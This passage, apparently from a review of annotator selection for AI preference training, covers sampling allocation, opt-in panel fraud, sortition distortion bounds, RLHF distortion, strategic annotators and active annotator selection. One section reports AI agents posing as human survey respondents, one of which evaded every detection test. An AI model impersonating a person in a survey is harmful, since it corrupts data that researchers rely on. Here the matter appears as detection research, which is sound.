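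One remedy is to choose people one at a time, allowing for uncertainty about the spreads. If a group has m answers so far, one more reduces the variance by W²s²/(m(m + 1)). After ten answers from each cluster, another person from A reduces it over four times as much as another from B and 49 times as much as another from C. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) draws a plausible value of s for each group at random, given the answers so far, and then samples from the group where one more answer would reduce the variance most. The value drawn for a group with few answers is sometimes high, so the method never rules that group out for good.

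In a replay of CivilComments, a set of real online comments, the method's error was about 8% higher than it would have been if the spreads had been known. Its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation, while the simple two-wave rule could do more than ten times worse after a small first wave. The test grouped comments rather than people, but the mathematics is the same.

A cruder safeguard is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to every group before estimating s. If all ten people sampled from A approve, the estimate for A is then 0.28, close to the true 0.3. None of these methods can do better than the Neyman allocation, which needed only five fewer people per 100 here. They are more useful when answers are scores on a long scale, because groups can then differ much more in spread.

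### What weights cannot repair

If nobody from C is in the annotator pool, the developer can only reweight A and B, and the estimate settles at 81% no matter how many people answer. Using B as a stand-in for C lowers the estimate to 78%, but only because B happens to be closer to C than A is.

Quotas, which fix the number of people with each trait, have a related weakness, which is that they correct an estimate only if those traits predict the answers. Suppose volunteers are 85% A, 10% B and 5% C, and age is unrelated to cluster. Their average approval is 82%, and it stays at 82% after the developer matches the population's ages perfectly. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Public opinion trends in American society*. American men and women differ in how well they think they understand politics but not in turnout, so a gender quota matters much more for a question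 about understanding than for one about turnout. A survey with many questions may need different quotas for each. Annotation projects have thousands of questions, and only rating studies can show which traits predict the answers.

Choosing the right groups does not prevent bias if the people who volunteer differ from the other members of their group. Suppose that in every cluster, people who like the disputed kind of answer are twice as likely to join an annotation platform, perhaps because they like chatbots in general. Approval among volunteers is then 95% in A, 67% in B and 18% in C. Weighting the clusters perfectly gives 81%, and a million volunteers would give the same wrong figure with a tiny standard error. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter cite research finding that crowd workers are younger, better educated and poorer than the population, and spend more time at home and alone. Weights can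 correct for the first three differences, but a developer asking whether a chatbot should act as a friend might worry more about the time spent at home and alone.

Random sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can refuse to take part. Druckman and colleagues report that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who refuse would have answered like those who take part. Refusals have evidently biased presidential election polls, since Trump supporters are less likely to take part and demographic weighting has not corrected for this. Volunteer samples have predicted those votes at least as well as random ones. For most other questions, Druckman and colleagues conclude that random samples are usually more accurate.

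### Who answers on an online panel

Most online panels are opt-in, meaning people sign themselves up. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels with high-quality government surveys. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points for people aged 65 and over, but 11.2 points for those aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults. The random panels' average error was below 4 points in every group.

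Much of the opt-in error seems to come from respondents who lie. Only 0.1% of American adults had received three or four of the government benefits the survey asked about, but 6% to 9% of opt-in respondents said they had, as did 15% to 18% of those who gave their age as under 30. Pew's researchers suspect that people hoping for payment say yes to everything to avoid being screened out, and give false ages and ethnicities too.

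False identities are especially damaging when a developer oversamples a small group. If a fifth of the people who claim to belong to C are impostors who answer at random, C's measured approval rises from 10% to 18%, while the overall estimate moves by less than a percentage point. A check on the total would miss the error, and sampling more people from C would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, describes a survey in which more than a quarter of the people identifying as Macedonian Orthodox were Black or Hispanic, a result its organisers found unbelievable. In one American criminal case, prosecutors say that a survey firm's leaders paid people to pose as genuine respondents as part of a $10 million fraud.

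Quotas may make this worse. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, with 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, in demographics and in other ways, but their answers were often less attentive or honest. Two attention checks early in the survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

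People can now also send an AI agent to answer for them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people they watched in person, to AI agents and to respondents from seven platforms. The share who failed at least one of five tests, such as whether their typing looked human, was 2.4% for the people tested in person, 6% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July.

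*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reported less alarming results. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, it found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The lead author works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, so the result deserves some caution. The two studies also measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues' tests can catch a real person who pastes in text, while the ten-platform study's main test looked for automated software. The ten-platform study also found that differences in care and honesty among human respondents mattered several times more than agents did.

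For a developer, a person who copies a chatbot's opinion is nearly as bad as an AI agent, because the reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences instead of a person's. Such copying seems fairly common in tasks that involve writing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. People may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to click on one of two answers, unless the answers are long and technical.

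AI responses can also shift results in a particular direction. Respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests rated the use of AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. Removing them lowered the average Mechanical Turk rating from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person.

Detection still works against most AI agents. The only agent that evaded every test it faced was designed by someone who knew the tests in advance, and running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. This cost barrier will weaken as AI gets cheaper. Stricter identity checks would help, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse them. A developer could then end up with a pool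 of verified humans that lacks some of the rarest views.

A developer who can't afford random recruitment for a whole project could still check its results by giving some of the same comparisons to a few hundred randomly recruited people. With 400 people, the standard error for the disputed kind of answer is about 2.2 points, so the check would usually detect the 7-point error from self-selection in the example above. The check is weaker if the people who ignore survey invitations are also the sort who would never join an annotation platform.

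## How well a small panel can decide for a population

An estimate can be a few percentage points off without changing the decision a developer bases on it. If a poll of the invented population puts approval of the disputed kind of answer at 68% instead of the true 74%, the majority is still in favor. A developer may therefore care less about how accurately a panel measures opinion than about how much the population loses when the panel decides for it.

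Researchers have studied this loss for sortition, the practice of choosing a deciding body by lot. Whether random selection gives people the right to decide is a separate question from whether they decide well. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly selected members and a chair appointed by the government, and its work led to a national referendum on abortion. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) gives the usual size of such bodies as a few hundred people.

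### Measuring a bad decision by distance

In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) treat people and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a person the further away it lies. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. Metric distortion is the whole population's total distance to that option divided by its total distance to the best available option. This ratio is averaged over the panels a lottery might draw and taken in the worst possible arrangement of people and options. A distortion of 1 means the panel does as well as the population could.

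Suppose chatbot answers range from blunt (0) to gentle (10), 70% of people prefer 0 and 30% prefer 10, and a panel votes between an answer at each end. The blunt answer is an average of 3 units from people's preferences, and the gentle one is 7. A random panel of three has a majority who prefer the gentle answer 22% of the time, so the panel's choice is 3.86 units away on average, or 1.29 times the best possible distance. The ratio falls to 1.10 with 11 members and 1.02 with 25.

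Any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat has a distortion of at most 3, even if the panel has one member. The distance between the panel's choice and the best option is at most twice the panel members' average distance from the best option, because otherwise they would have picked the best option. Since everyone has the same chance of a seat, panel members are, on average over the lottery, as far from the best option as the population is. Each person's expected distance from the panel's choice is therefore at most their own distance from the best option plus twice the population's average distance from it. Averaged over everyone, this is three times the population's average distance from the best option. If a developer picks a small panel without any randomness, the distortion can be close to 5.

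Giving everyone an equal chance of selection does not guarantee a distortion close to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a lottery in which a coin toss picks one end of a line and everyone at that end joins the panel. Each person has a 50% chance, and the panel contains half the population, but the distortion can still approach 2.

### Why the number of options matters so little

Uniform selection, in which every possible panel of a given size is equally likely, does much better. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a distortion of 1 + ε needs a panel whose size grows in proportion to

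ln(m/ε) / ε²

where m is the number of options and ε is the loss the developer will accept. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula.

The logarithm arises because each bad option is a separate way for the panel to go wrong. The panel can choose a particular bad option only if enough of its members like that option more than the population does, and the chance of this falls exponentially as the panel grows. With m options, there are up to m such errors, so each must be about m times less likely to keep the overall risk the same. Because the chance of each error falls exponentially, the number of extra people needed grows only as ln(m).

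The constants in the proof are large, so it requires about 12,000 people to keep the loss to at most 10% with ten options, and about 17,700 with a thousand options. If the developer accepts a loss of 50%, about 400 people are enough for ten options. The proof guarantees that these sizes are enough for every arrangement, but an easy case can need far fewer people, as with the panel of 25 in the example above.

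A language model can also give far more than a thousand possible replies. If a reply consists of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm of the number of possible replies is about 1,150, and the proof requires a panel of 1.4 million people. The theorem is more useful for a panel that compares a handful of drafts or policies than for one that has to find the best possible reply.

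### Fair Greedy Capture

A guarantee about the average panel is little comfort to a developer who draws a bad one and trains a model on it. Fair Greedy Capture, an algorithm by Ebadian and Micha that Caragiannis and colleagues analyse, limits how bad the panel can be. It needs to know where everyone is in the space. To fill 10 seats from 1,000 people, it works as follows:

1. Divide the population by the number of seats, which gives 100 people per seat.
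2. Draw a circle around every person and expand all the circles at the same speed until one of them contains 100 people.
3. Seat one of those 100 at random and set the other 99 aside.
4. Keep expanding the circles and repeat the process with the people who remain.
5. If fewer than 100 people remain, which can happen when the numbers don't divide evenly, give each of them a 1 in 100 chance of a single seat. Then fill any empty seats at random from everyone not yet on the panel.

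If the members of each hypothetical cluster are all at the same point, the algorithm always selects seven people from A, two from B and one from C, whereas a uniform draw can leave C out. The result is the same as proportional stratified sampling, but nobody has to name the groups in advance, and each person still has the same chance of being selected.

For panels of three or more, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every panel the algorithm can draw has a distortion of at most 127. This is a weak guarantee. In their example of a bad uniform draw, all k seats go to the only k people who disagree with everyone else, and the distortion is (n − k)/k for a population of n. With 1,000 people and ten seats, that is 99, which is still within the bound. With a million people and the same ten seats, it is almost 100,000, far above the bound, so the guarantee is much more useful. The best possible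 bound is unknown and could be far below 127.

In tests on survey records of 32,561 Americans and 2,498 Austrians, the algorithm had lower average distortion than uniform selection at almost every panel size. Uniform selection also produced more very bad panels. In the American data, about 8% of people were at the same point, and some uniform panels had too few of them.

But the researchers computed the distances from traits such as sex, education and marital status, and used the people themselves as the options. The tests therefore assume that people with similar traits want similar things. If that is false, Fair Greedy Capture spreads its seats across groups that don't reflect what people want. Everyone would still have an equal chance of being picked, so the limit of 3 on average would hold, but the method would no longer protect against a bad draw.

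### What knowing people's features buys

Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, ask how large a panel drawn uniformly at random must be when the organisers know nothing about anyone. They call a panel representative of a feature if the feature's distribution in the panel is close to its distribution in the population. They measure closeness by how far people's values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the difference in percentages. To be within ε on every feature in a list, with a chance of failure δ, the panel's size must be proportional to (log of the number of features + log(1/δ))/ε². A developer who wants the panel to match on 100 features instead of ten therefore needs only a modestly larger panel.

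Brustle and colleagues also remove the dependence on the number of options. If options are points in a space with t dimensions, a panel of a size proportional to t × log(1/ε)/ε² comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the best choice on average, even with infinitely many options. This is more encouraging for language models, provided that people's preferences among answers depend on a few things such as length and tone. A similar result holds for dividing a budget among projects, with the number of projects in place of t. They also show that the required size can grow in proportion to t or to the number of projects, so no better analysis could reduce it to the logarithm of either.

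Serious mistakes are easier to prevent. A panel's choice counts as a serious mistake if its distance from the best point is more than a fixed multiple of the population's average distance from that point. For any multiple above 2, the chance of such a mistake falls exponentially with panel size. If a panel of some size is guaranteed to fail at most 1% of the time, doubling its size lowers that limit to about 0.01%.

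Knowing people's features therefore protects against an unlucky panel but does not always allow a smaller one. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with about ten million options, no method of choosing 50 people can guarantee a loss of 3.3% or less. In the cases used in this proof, everyone is equally far from everyone else, so features don't help predict who would agree with whom. Real features usually do help, which is presumably why Fair Greedy Capture did better in the tests. Brustle and colleagues prefer uniform selection partly because people's preferences, unlike their ages, are hard for organisers to observe or check.

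A uniform draw is an idealisation. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that organisers invite a large random sample, many people decline, and an algorithm then picks the panel from the volunteers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply this last step to AI training. Their pool is PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings that records raters' demographics. They set quotas for seven traits of American adults and found that the largest panel that could stay within 10% of every target had 145 people. Their lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow. They either train on the panel alone or keep everyone and weight each rater by the chance of being drawn. The weighting gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery might produce.

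None of the theorems above covers this procedure, because the raters volunteered and their chances of selection differed. The quotas covered demographics but not where people lived, so the panel also included raters from outside the United States.

### A perfect sample that still misleads

A panel that minimises its members' total distance takes into account how strongly each member feels. Training from comparisons records only which answer each person picked, so it can lead to the wrong result even with a perfect sample.

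Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y by 2 units, and 40% prefer Y to X by 10 units, in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person's less-liked answer is worth zero to them, X is worth an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units across the population, and Y is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. People would be much better off on average with Y.

In a single comparison, X's supporters pick X 88% of the time and Y's supporters almost never do, so X gets about 53% of the choices (0.6 × 0.88). A reward model gives X the higher score, and if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak enough, training makes X nearly the only answer. Asking a million people instead of a thousand would only make the developer more certain that X wins.

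Y's supporters can't change this result by caring more. They already pick Y almost every time, so a preference of 100 units looks the same as one of 10. X's supporters sometimes pick Y, and how often they do so indicates how strongly they prefer X. If they preferred X by only 1 unit, they would pick Y more often, and Y would win 56% of comparisons. X wins a majority only if its supporters prefer it by more than about 1.6 units. Comparisons can therefore measure the strength of people's preferences only when their answers vary.

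*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example with a 70/30 split. It explains that, under certain assumptions about the data, standard training weights each person's preferences by how variable their choices are, so people who feel strongly count least. In a simulation, the paper's alternative training method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. But the method's guarantee requires people's preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average. They aren't in the 60/40 case, and the method would pick X there too.

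Calling X the wrong answer assumes that one person's units can be compared with another's and that stronger feelings should count for more. Someone who believes in one person, one vote could reply that X should win because 60% is a majority. The example is a problem for developers who want to maximise average benefit, but others have reason to be cautious too. Comparisons don't count votes exactly either, and X would lose despite its 60% majority if its supporters cared a little less.

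### How bad can it get?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the worst case. Each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry rule, with β setting how reliably they pick the answer they value more. Distortion here is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained system delivers. Each sampled user gives one comparison, and the number of users is unlimited, so sampling error plays no part. Even then, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

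(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people pick the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so the population might get less than half the benefit it could have had. The limit rises with β, from about 1.08 when β is 1 to about 5 when β is 10, because reliable annotators reveal less about how strongly they feel.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With these numbers, every pair of answers splits 50/50. The special answer is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others about 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. But the developer sees only ties and has to guess, and with many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss the special one.

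Asking each person several questions could help, because a developer who knows which choices came from the same person might notice that a few people always pick the special answer. Most methods would still fail. Gölz and colleagues extend the limit to any method that avoids answers that lose to every other answer by majority vote, which includes both standard training and its main rival in their paper. Asking someone the same question repeatedly would in principle reveal how strong their preference is, but a person who prefers Y by 5 units would pick the other answer only about once in 150 times, and one who prefers it by 10 only about once in 22,000. The repeated answers would also have to be independent, but people remember what they said.

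That rival, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion matches the limit exactly. Standard training's distortion can be about twice the limit when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If the developer picks the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, standard training's distortion has no upper bound. The choice of which answers to show people can therefore do as much damage as the choice of people. In the 60/40 example, though, Nash learning would also choose X, since X wins the only comparison.

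### Different answers for different groups

Some of this loss disappears if the system can give different people different answers. Giving X to the 60% and Y to the 40% yields an average of 5.2, which is better than either answer alone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a training method for this purpose. The developer names the groups beforehand, and they may overlap, as women and retired people do. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes for that user's groups, asks for one comparison and updates the mixes. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single mix for that group, stays within the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If almost everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, that group's distortion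 approaches 1, as long as the penalty allows the system to give that answer.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so naming many groups adds little to it. Small groups require much more data. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the full population takes about 100 times as many users overall, because only one user in 100 belongs to the group.

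In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee suits the method because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The method can't help when a single decision must apply to everyone, such as whether a system should give out information that could be used to hurt others. The developer also has to know which groups each user belongs to, and if group membership doesn't predict preferences, the method doesn't improve the worst case.

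### If annotators answer strategically

These results assume that people answer honestly. A panel can minimise its members' total distance only if they reveal their positions, and Gölz and colleagues assume that every choice follows from the person's real preferences. The theorems also assume that people have a preference to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt in many cases. A careless annotator with strong views is also indistinguishable from a careful one with weak views.

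Honesty matters most when the noise in people's answers shows how strong their preferences are. In the version of the example where 60% prefer X by only 1 unit, Y gets 56% of the choices if everyone answers honestly. If X's supporters realise that they can change the result by picking X every time, X wins with 60%. Y's supporters can't respond, because they were already picking Y every time. Asking people to rate the strength of their preferences wouldn't help, since X's supporters could claim 10 units.

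With three or more answers, people can also gain by lying about answers they don't want. If every pair is compared equally often, standard training ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people firmly rank X above Y above Z, and 40% firmly rank Y above Z above X.

| Answer | Comparisons won if everyone is honest | If X's supporters pick Z over Y |
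|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 70% | 40% |
| Z | 20% | 50% |

Y wins when everyone is honest, but X's supporters can make X win by pretending to prefer Z, their least favorite, to Y. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators have this kind of incentive once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single annotator can pull the system away from what everyone else wants by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators may deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either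 always obey the same person or always choose between the same two options.

Their own method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Someone already above the median can't move it by exaggerating. The method is approximately strategyproof if the developer has enough varied data from each annotator and can adjust the features independently. But it also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so X wins again in the 60/40 example because the median person prefers it by 2 units.

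Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic about ordinary training. They treat each request as a choice between two answers and show that training on pooled judgments has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each request and using that person's choice. Annotators with firm preferences gain nothing by lying, but those whose answers are noisy can gain by exaggerating. Following random annotators can be arbitrarily bad for average benefit when a few people care intensely, but the researchers found only limited losses in four real datasets, including one of 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Some people still ended up worse off than if the system had picked answers at random.

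That is a reason to think cases like the 60/40 example are less common than the worst-case theorems might suggest. It is not conclusive, because the researchers inferred how strong people's preferences were from their choices, which is hard when people are nearly always sure.

Most paid annotators probably have little reason to manipulate the results, as they don't know how the developer combines their answers and each has a tiny influence. But each member of a published panel of 145 people has far more influence than one annotator among thousands, and a company or political group would know whom to approach. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes giving people more influence or money over time if they answer truthfully. This is easier for questions with checkable answers than for matters of taste, where a developer may be unable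 to tell a lie from an unusual opinion.

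## Choosing the annotator whose answer is most informative

A lottery ignores how much each person's answer would teach the developer. When judgments are expensive, the developer might prefer to put each question to the annotator whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. Statisticians have developed methods for doing this, usually by assuming that all annotators want the same things and differ only in how reliably they report them. Even then, the most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask. If the assumption is false, these methods can lead the developer to stop asking a minority altogether.

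### What one answer is worth

The rationality parameter, β, multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the scores of two answers differ by s, an annotator picks the higher-scoring one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

An annotator with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost never picks the lower-scoring answer. A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula. "Rationality" is a loose name for β, since tiredness, haste or ignorance of the subject would all lower it.

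Fisher information measures how much an answer helps to pin down an unknown quantity, in this case the gap s. If each of n answers carries information I, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI). To calculate I, take the rate at which p changes as s changes, square it, and divide by the variance of the answer. The rate is βp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), which leaves

I = β² × p(1 − p)

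The second factor is the slope of the logistic curve at βs. A higher β raises the first factor because the answer becomes more sensitive to the gap, but it lowers the second because the answer becomes more predictable.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 0.2 | Information, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
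| 2 | 88% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 1.36 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9 | 0.17 | below 0.0001 |

When the gap s is 1, information peaks at a β of about 2.4. A developer would need 264 answers from an annotator with a β of 5 to match the precision of 100 answers from one with a β of 2.4. In general, information peaks when βs is about 2.4, so the ideal annotator for measuring a gap gets that comparison right about 92% of the time. That annotator would be very reliable if the options are nearly tied, but rather unreliable if one is much better.

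As in the 60/40 example, someone who always picks the same answer shows which answer is better but not by how much.

If the developer only needs to know which answer is better, the more reliable annotator is the better choice. With a gap of 1 between the answers, a single judgment from the annotator with a β of 5 is right 99.3% of the time, while a majority of three judgments from the annotator with a β of 2.4 is right 98% of the time. However, standard training also uses the size of the gap, because it affects how often the finished system gives each answer.

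### When mistakes are useful

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect to choose whom to ask. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible set of scoring weights. For each annotator, it calculates how each answer they might give would change those probabilities and how much error would remain on average. It then selects the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the least error. The expected improvement from asking someone is called the value of information.

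Suppose a developer already knows that answer X is better than Y, and thinks the gap between them is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An annotator who never makes mistakes will pick X in both cases, so the developer learns nothing about the gap by asking. An annotator with a β of 1 picks X 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. If this annotator picks Y, the probability that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 85%. But if the developer knows that the gap is 2 and doesn't know which answer is better, the perfect annotator is more useful, because that annotator will always pick the better answer, while the other has a 12% chance of picking the worse one.

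The best annotator therefore changes as learning proceeds. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 annotators, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. In runs of 100 comparisons, repeated for 100 different sets of true preferences, their selection rule produced more accurate estimates of the preferences than always asking the most reliable annotator, choosing one at random or always using a β of 1. The rule selected reliable annotators at first, when their answers helped show which features people liked, and shifted towards less reliable ones, whose answers helped show how much people liked those features.

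The simulated annotators followed the formula exactly, and the algorithm started with their true β values. Real people's mistakes are informative only if they become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the formula assumes. An annotator might always know which answer is better but press the wrong button 8% of the time. A developer who assumed this person's β was 2.4 would infer a gap of about 1 for every comparison, even when the true gap was 3. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases in human judgment, which is a good reason to be careful about deliberately asking less reliable people.

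### Deciding whether to ask at all

Annotators also cost money, and sometimes the developer already knows enough without asking them. Freedman and colleagues model both considerations as a "hidden utility bandit." A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In their version, the system at each step either takes an option and collects a payoff it never sees, or pays an annotator to compare two outcomes.

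The active teacher selection algorithm keeps probabilities for the possible payoffs and simulates many possible futures before each step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total payoff after costs. The rule from Barnett and colleagues is based only on the next answer and doesn't include the price.

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on a simulated service that recommends research papers to a student and can ask any of three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. They ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The algorithm earned more reward than schedules that asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, and it learned the papers' relevance more accurately. Choosing which professor to ask also worked much better than asking one at random, which usually failed to find the best source of papers.

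These comparisons were easy to win because the professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answered at random, the second nearly at random, and the third was almost infallible. Even if one kind of paper beat another by 7 points of relevance, the second professor would prefer the better kind only 52% of the time. The fixed schedules also had to estimate relevance from that professor's answers. The experiment shows that a developer should avoid people who answer at random, but it gives little evidence about how to choose among annotators who are all fairly competent.

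Costs can change the choice even when reliability is clear. In a second simulation, of a vaccine trial, Freedman and colleagues treated COVID-19 tests as the annotators. A symptom survey had a β of 0.36 and cost $1.20, and a laboratory PCR test had a β of 2.54 and cost $62. For a gap of 1, the survey gives about a fourteenth of the information at about a fiftieth of the price, or almost four times as much information per dollar. Crowd workers could be a better choice than specialists for the same reason, provided the crowd workers' errors are independent.

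All of this requires knowing β, which Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate by giving everyone the same comparison. The logarithm of the odds that a person picks the better answer equals β times the gap between the two answers. Because the gap is the same for everyone, the developer can rank people by reliability without knowing its size. In a simulation with two annotators, whose β values were 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25. The method requires the developer to already know which answer is better.

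### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

So far the comparison has been fixed, and the developer has chosen only the person who judges it. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method for choosing the comparison and the person together. It uses optimal design, the branch of statistics that plans observations to make estimates as precise as possible.

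Their reward model gives each answer a score by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight that the model has to learn. With many weights, Fisher information becomes a matrix:

H = Σ β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

where z lists the differences between the two answers' features and the sum runs over all the judgments so far. The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and a larger determinant of H means a smaller ellipsoid. D-optimal design chooses observations to make this determinant as large as possible.

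One more judgment multiplies the determinant by

1 + β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

The last term is the current variance of the estimated gap, so a judgment is most useful when the comparison is uncertain and the person's answer would be informative about it. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and friendliness, and the information collected so far is 40 about accuracy and 2 about friendliness. The variance term is 1/40 for two answers that differ by one unit of accuracy and 1/2 for two that differ by one unit of friendliness. If the best available annotator supplies information of 0.44 about either comparison, the determinant grows by 1% for the accuracy comparison and 22% for the friendliness comparison, so the developer should ask about friendliness.

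The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's β for each topic from past judgments. Someone may be reliable about medicine and careless about law.
2. Collect a small initial set of judgments and estimate the weights.
3. Use the current weights to predict the score gap in every available comparison.
4. For every pairing of a comparison with an annotator, calculate β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z, and send the comparison with the highest value to the annotator in that pairing.
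5. Add the answer to the data, re-estimate the weights, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Re-estimating after each answer is slow, so in practice the algorithm takes the best 50 or 100 pairings at a time. The drawback is that it doesn't update its estimates within a batch, and the top 50 can include near-duplicates.

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of judgments grows, no other way of choosing comparisons and annotators gives a larger determinant. They also prove that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative, and conclude that questions about law should not go only to lawyers. The conclusion may be right, but in their model non-lawyers are useful because they make more mistakes, not because they have a different perspective. The model assumes that non-lawyers want exactly what lawyers want.

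### How much it helps

The main tests compare choosing both with choosing only one or neither.

| What the method chooses | Error in the simulation | Score of chosen responses, batches of 50 | Score of chosen responses, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

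In the simulation, 20 artificial annotators made 1,000 judgments on comparisons drawn from a pool of 10,000. Choosing the comparisons reduced the mean squared error much more than choosing the annotators, though doing both was best. The errors were large in absolute terms. All five true weights had a magnitude of 0.5, so guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of 1.25 if the errors are squared, or about 1.1 under the paper's unsquared definition.

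The simulation is also a poor test of the idea that less reliable annotators can be more informative. No annotator had a β above 2, so the most reliable one is also the most informative whenever the gap is below 1.2. The formulas that generated the 10,000 comparisons produce a larger gap in only a handful of them. Always asking the most reliable annotator would probably have done almost as well, but Liu and colleagues did not test that rule.

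To test the methods on real people's ratings, they used PRISM, the dataset behind the 145-person panel described above. They sorted its raters into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, and let each method use 5,000 judgments to train a reward model. Each reward model then picked one of the two to four recorded responses to a question, and the researchers looked up the score a person had given that response on a 100-point scale. At a batch size of 50, choosing both comparisons and annotators led to responses averaging 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection.

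A gain of one point is modest, and the results for the separate parts of the method are uneven. Choosing comparisons alone did worse than random selection at both batch sizes, although it had succeeded in the simulation. Choosing annotators alone did better than random selection at a batch size of 50 but worse at 100. Random selection should work equally well at either size, yet its score differed by 0.57 points between the two tests, slightly more than the full method's lead over it at a batch size of 100. Liu and colleagues report that this lead was statistically significant, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

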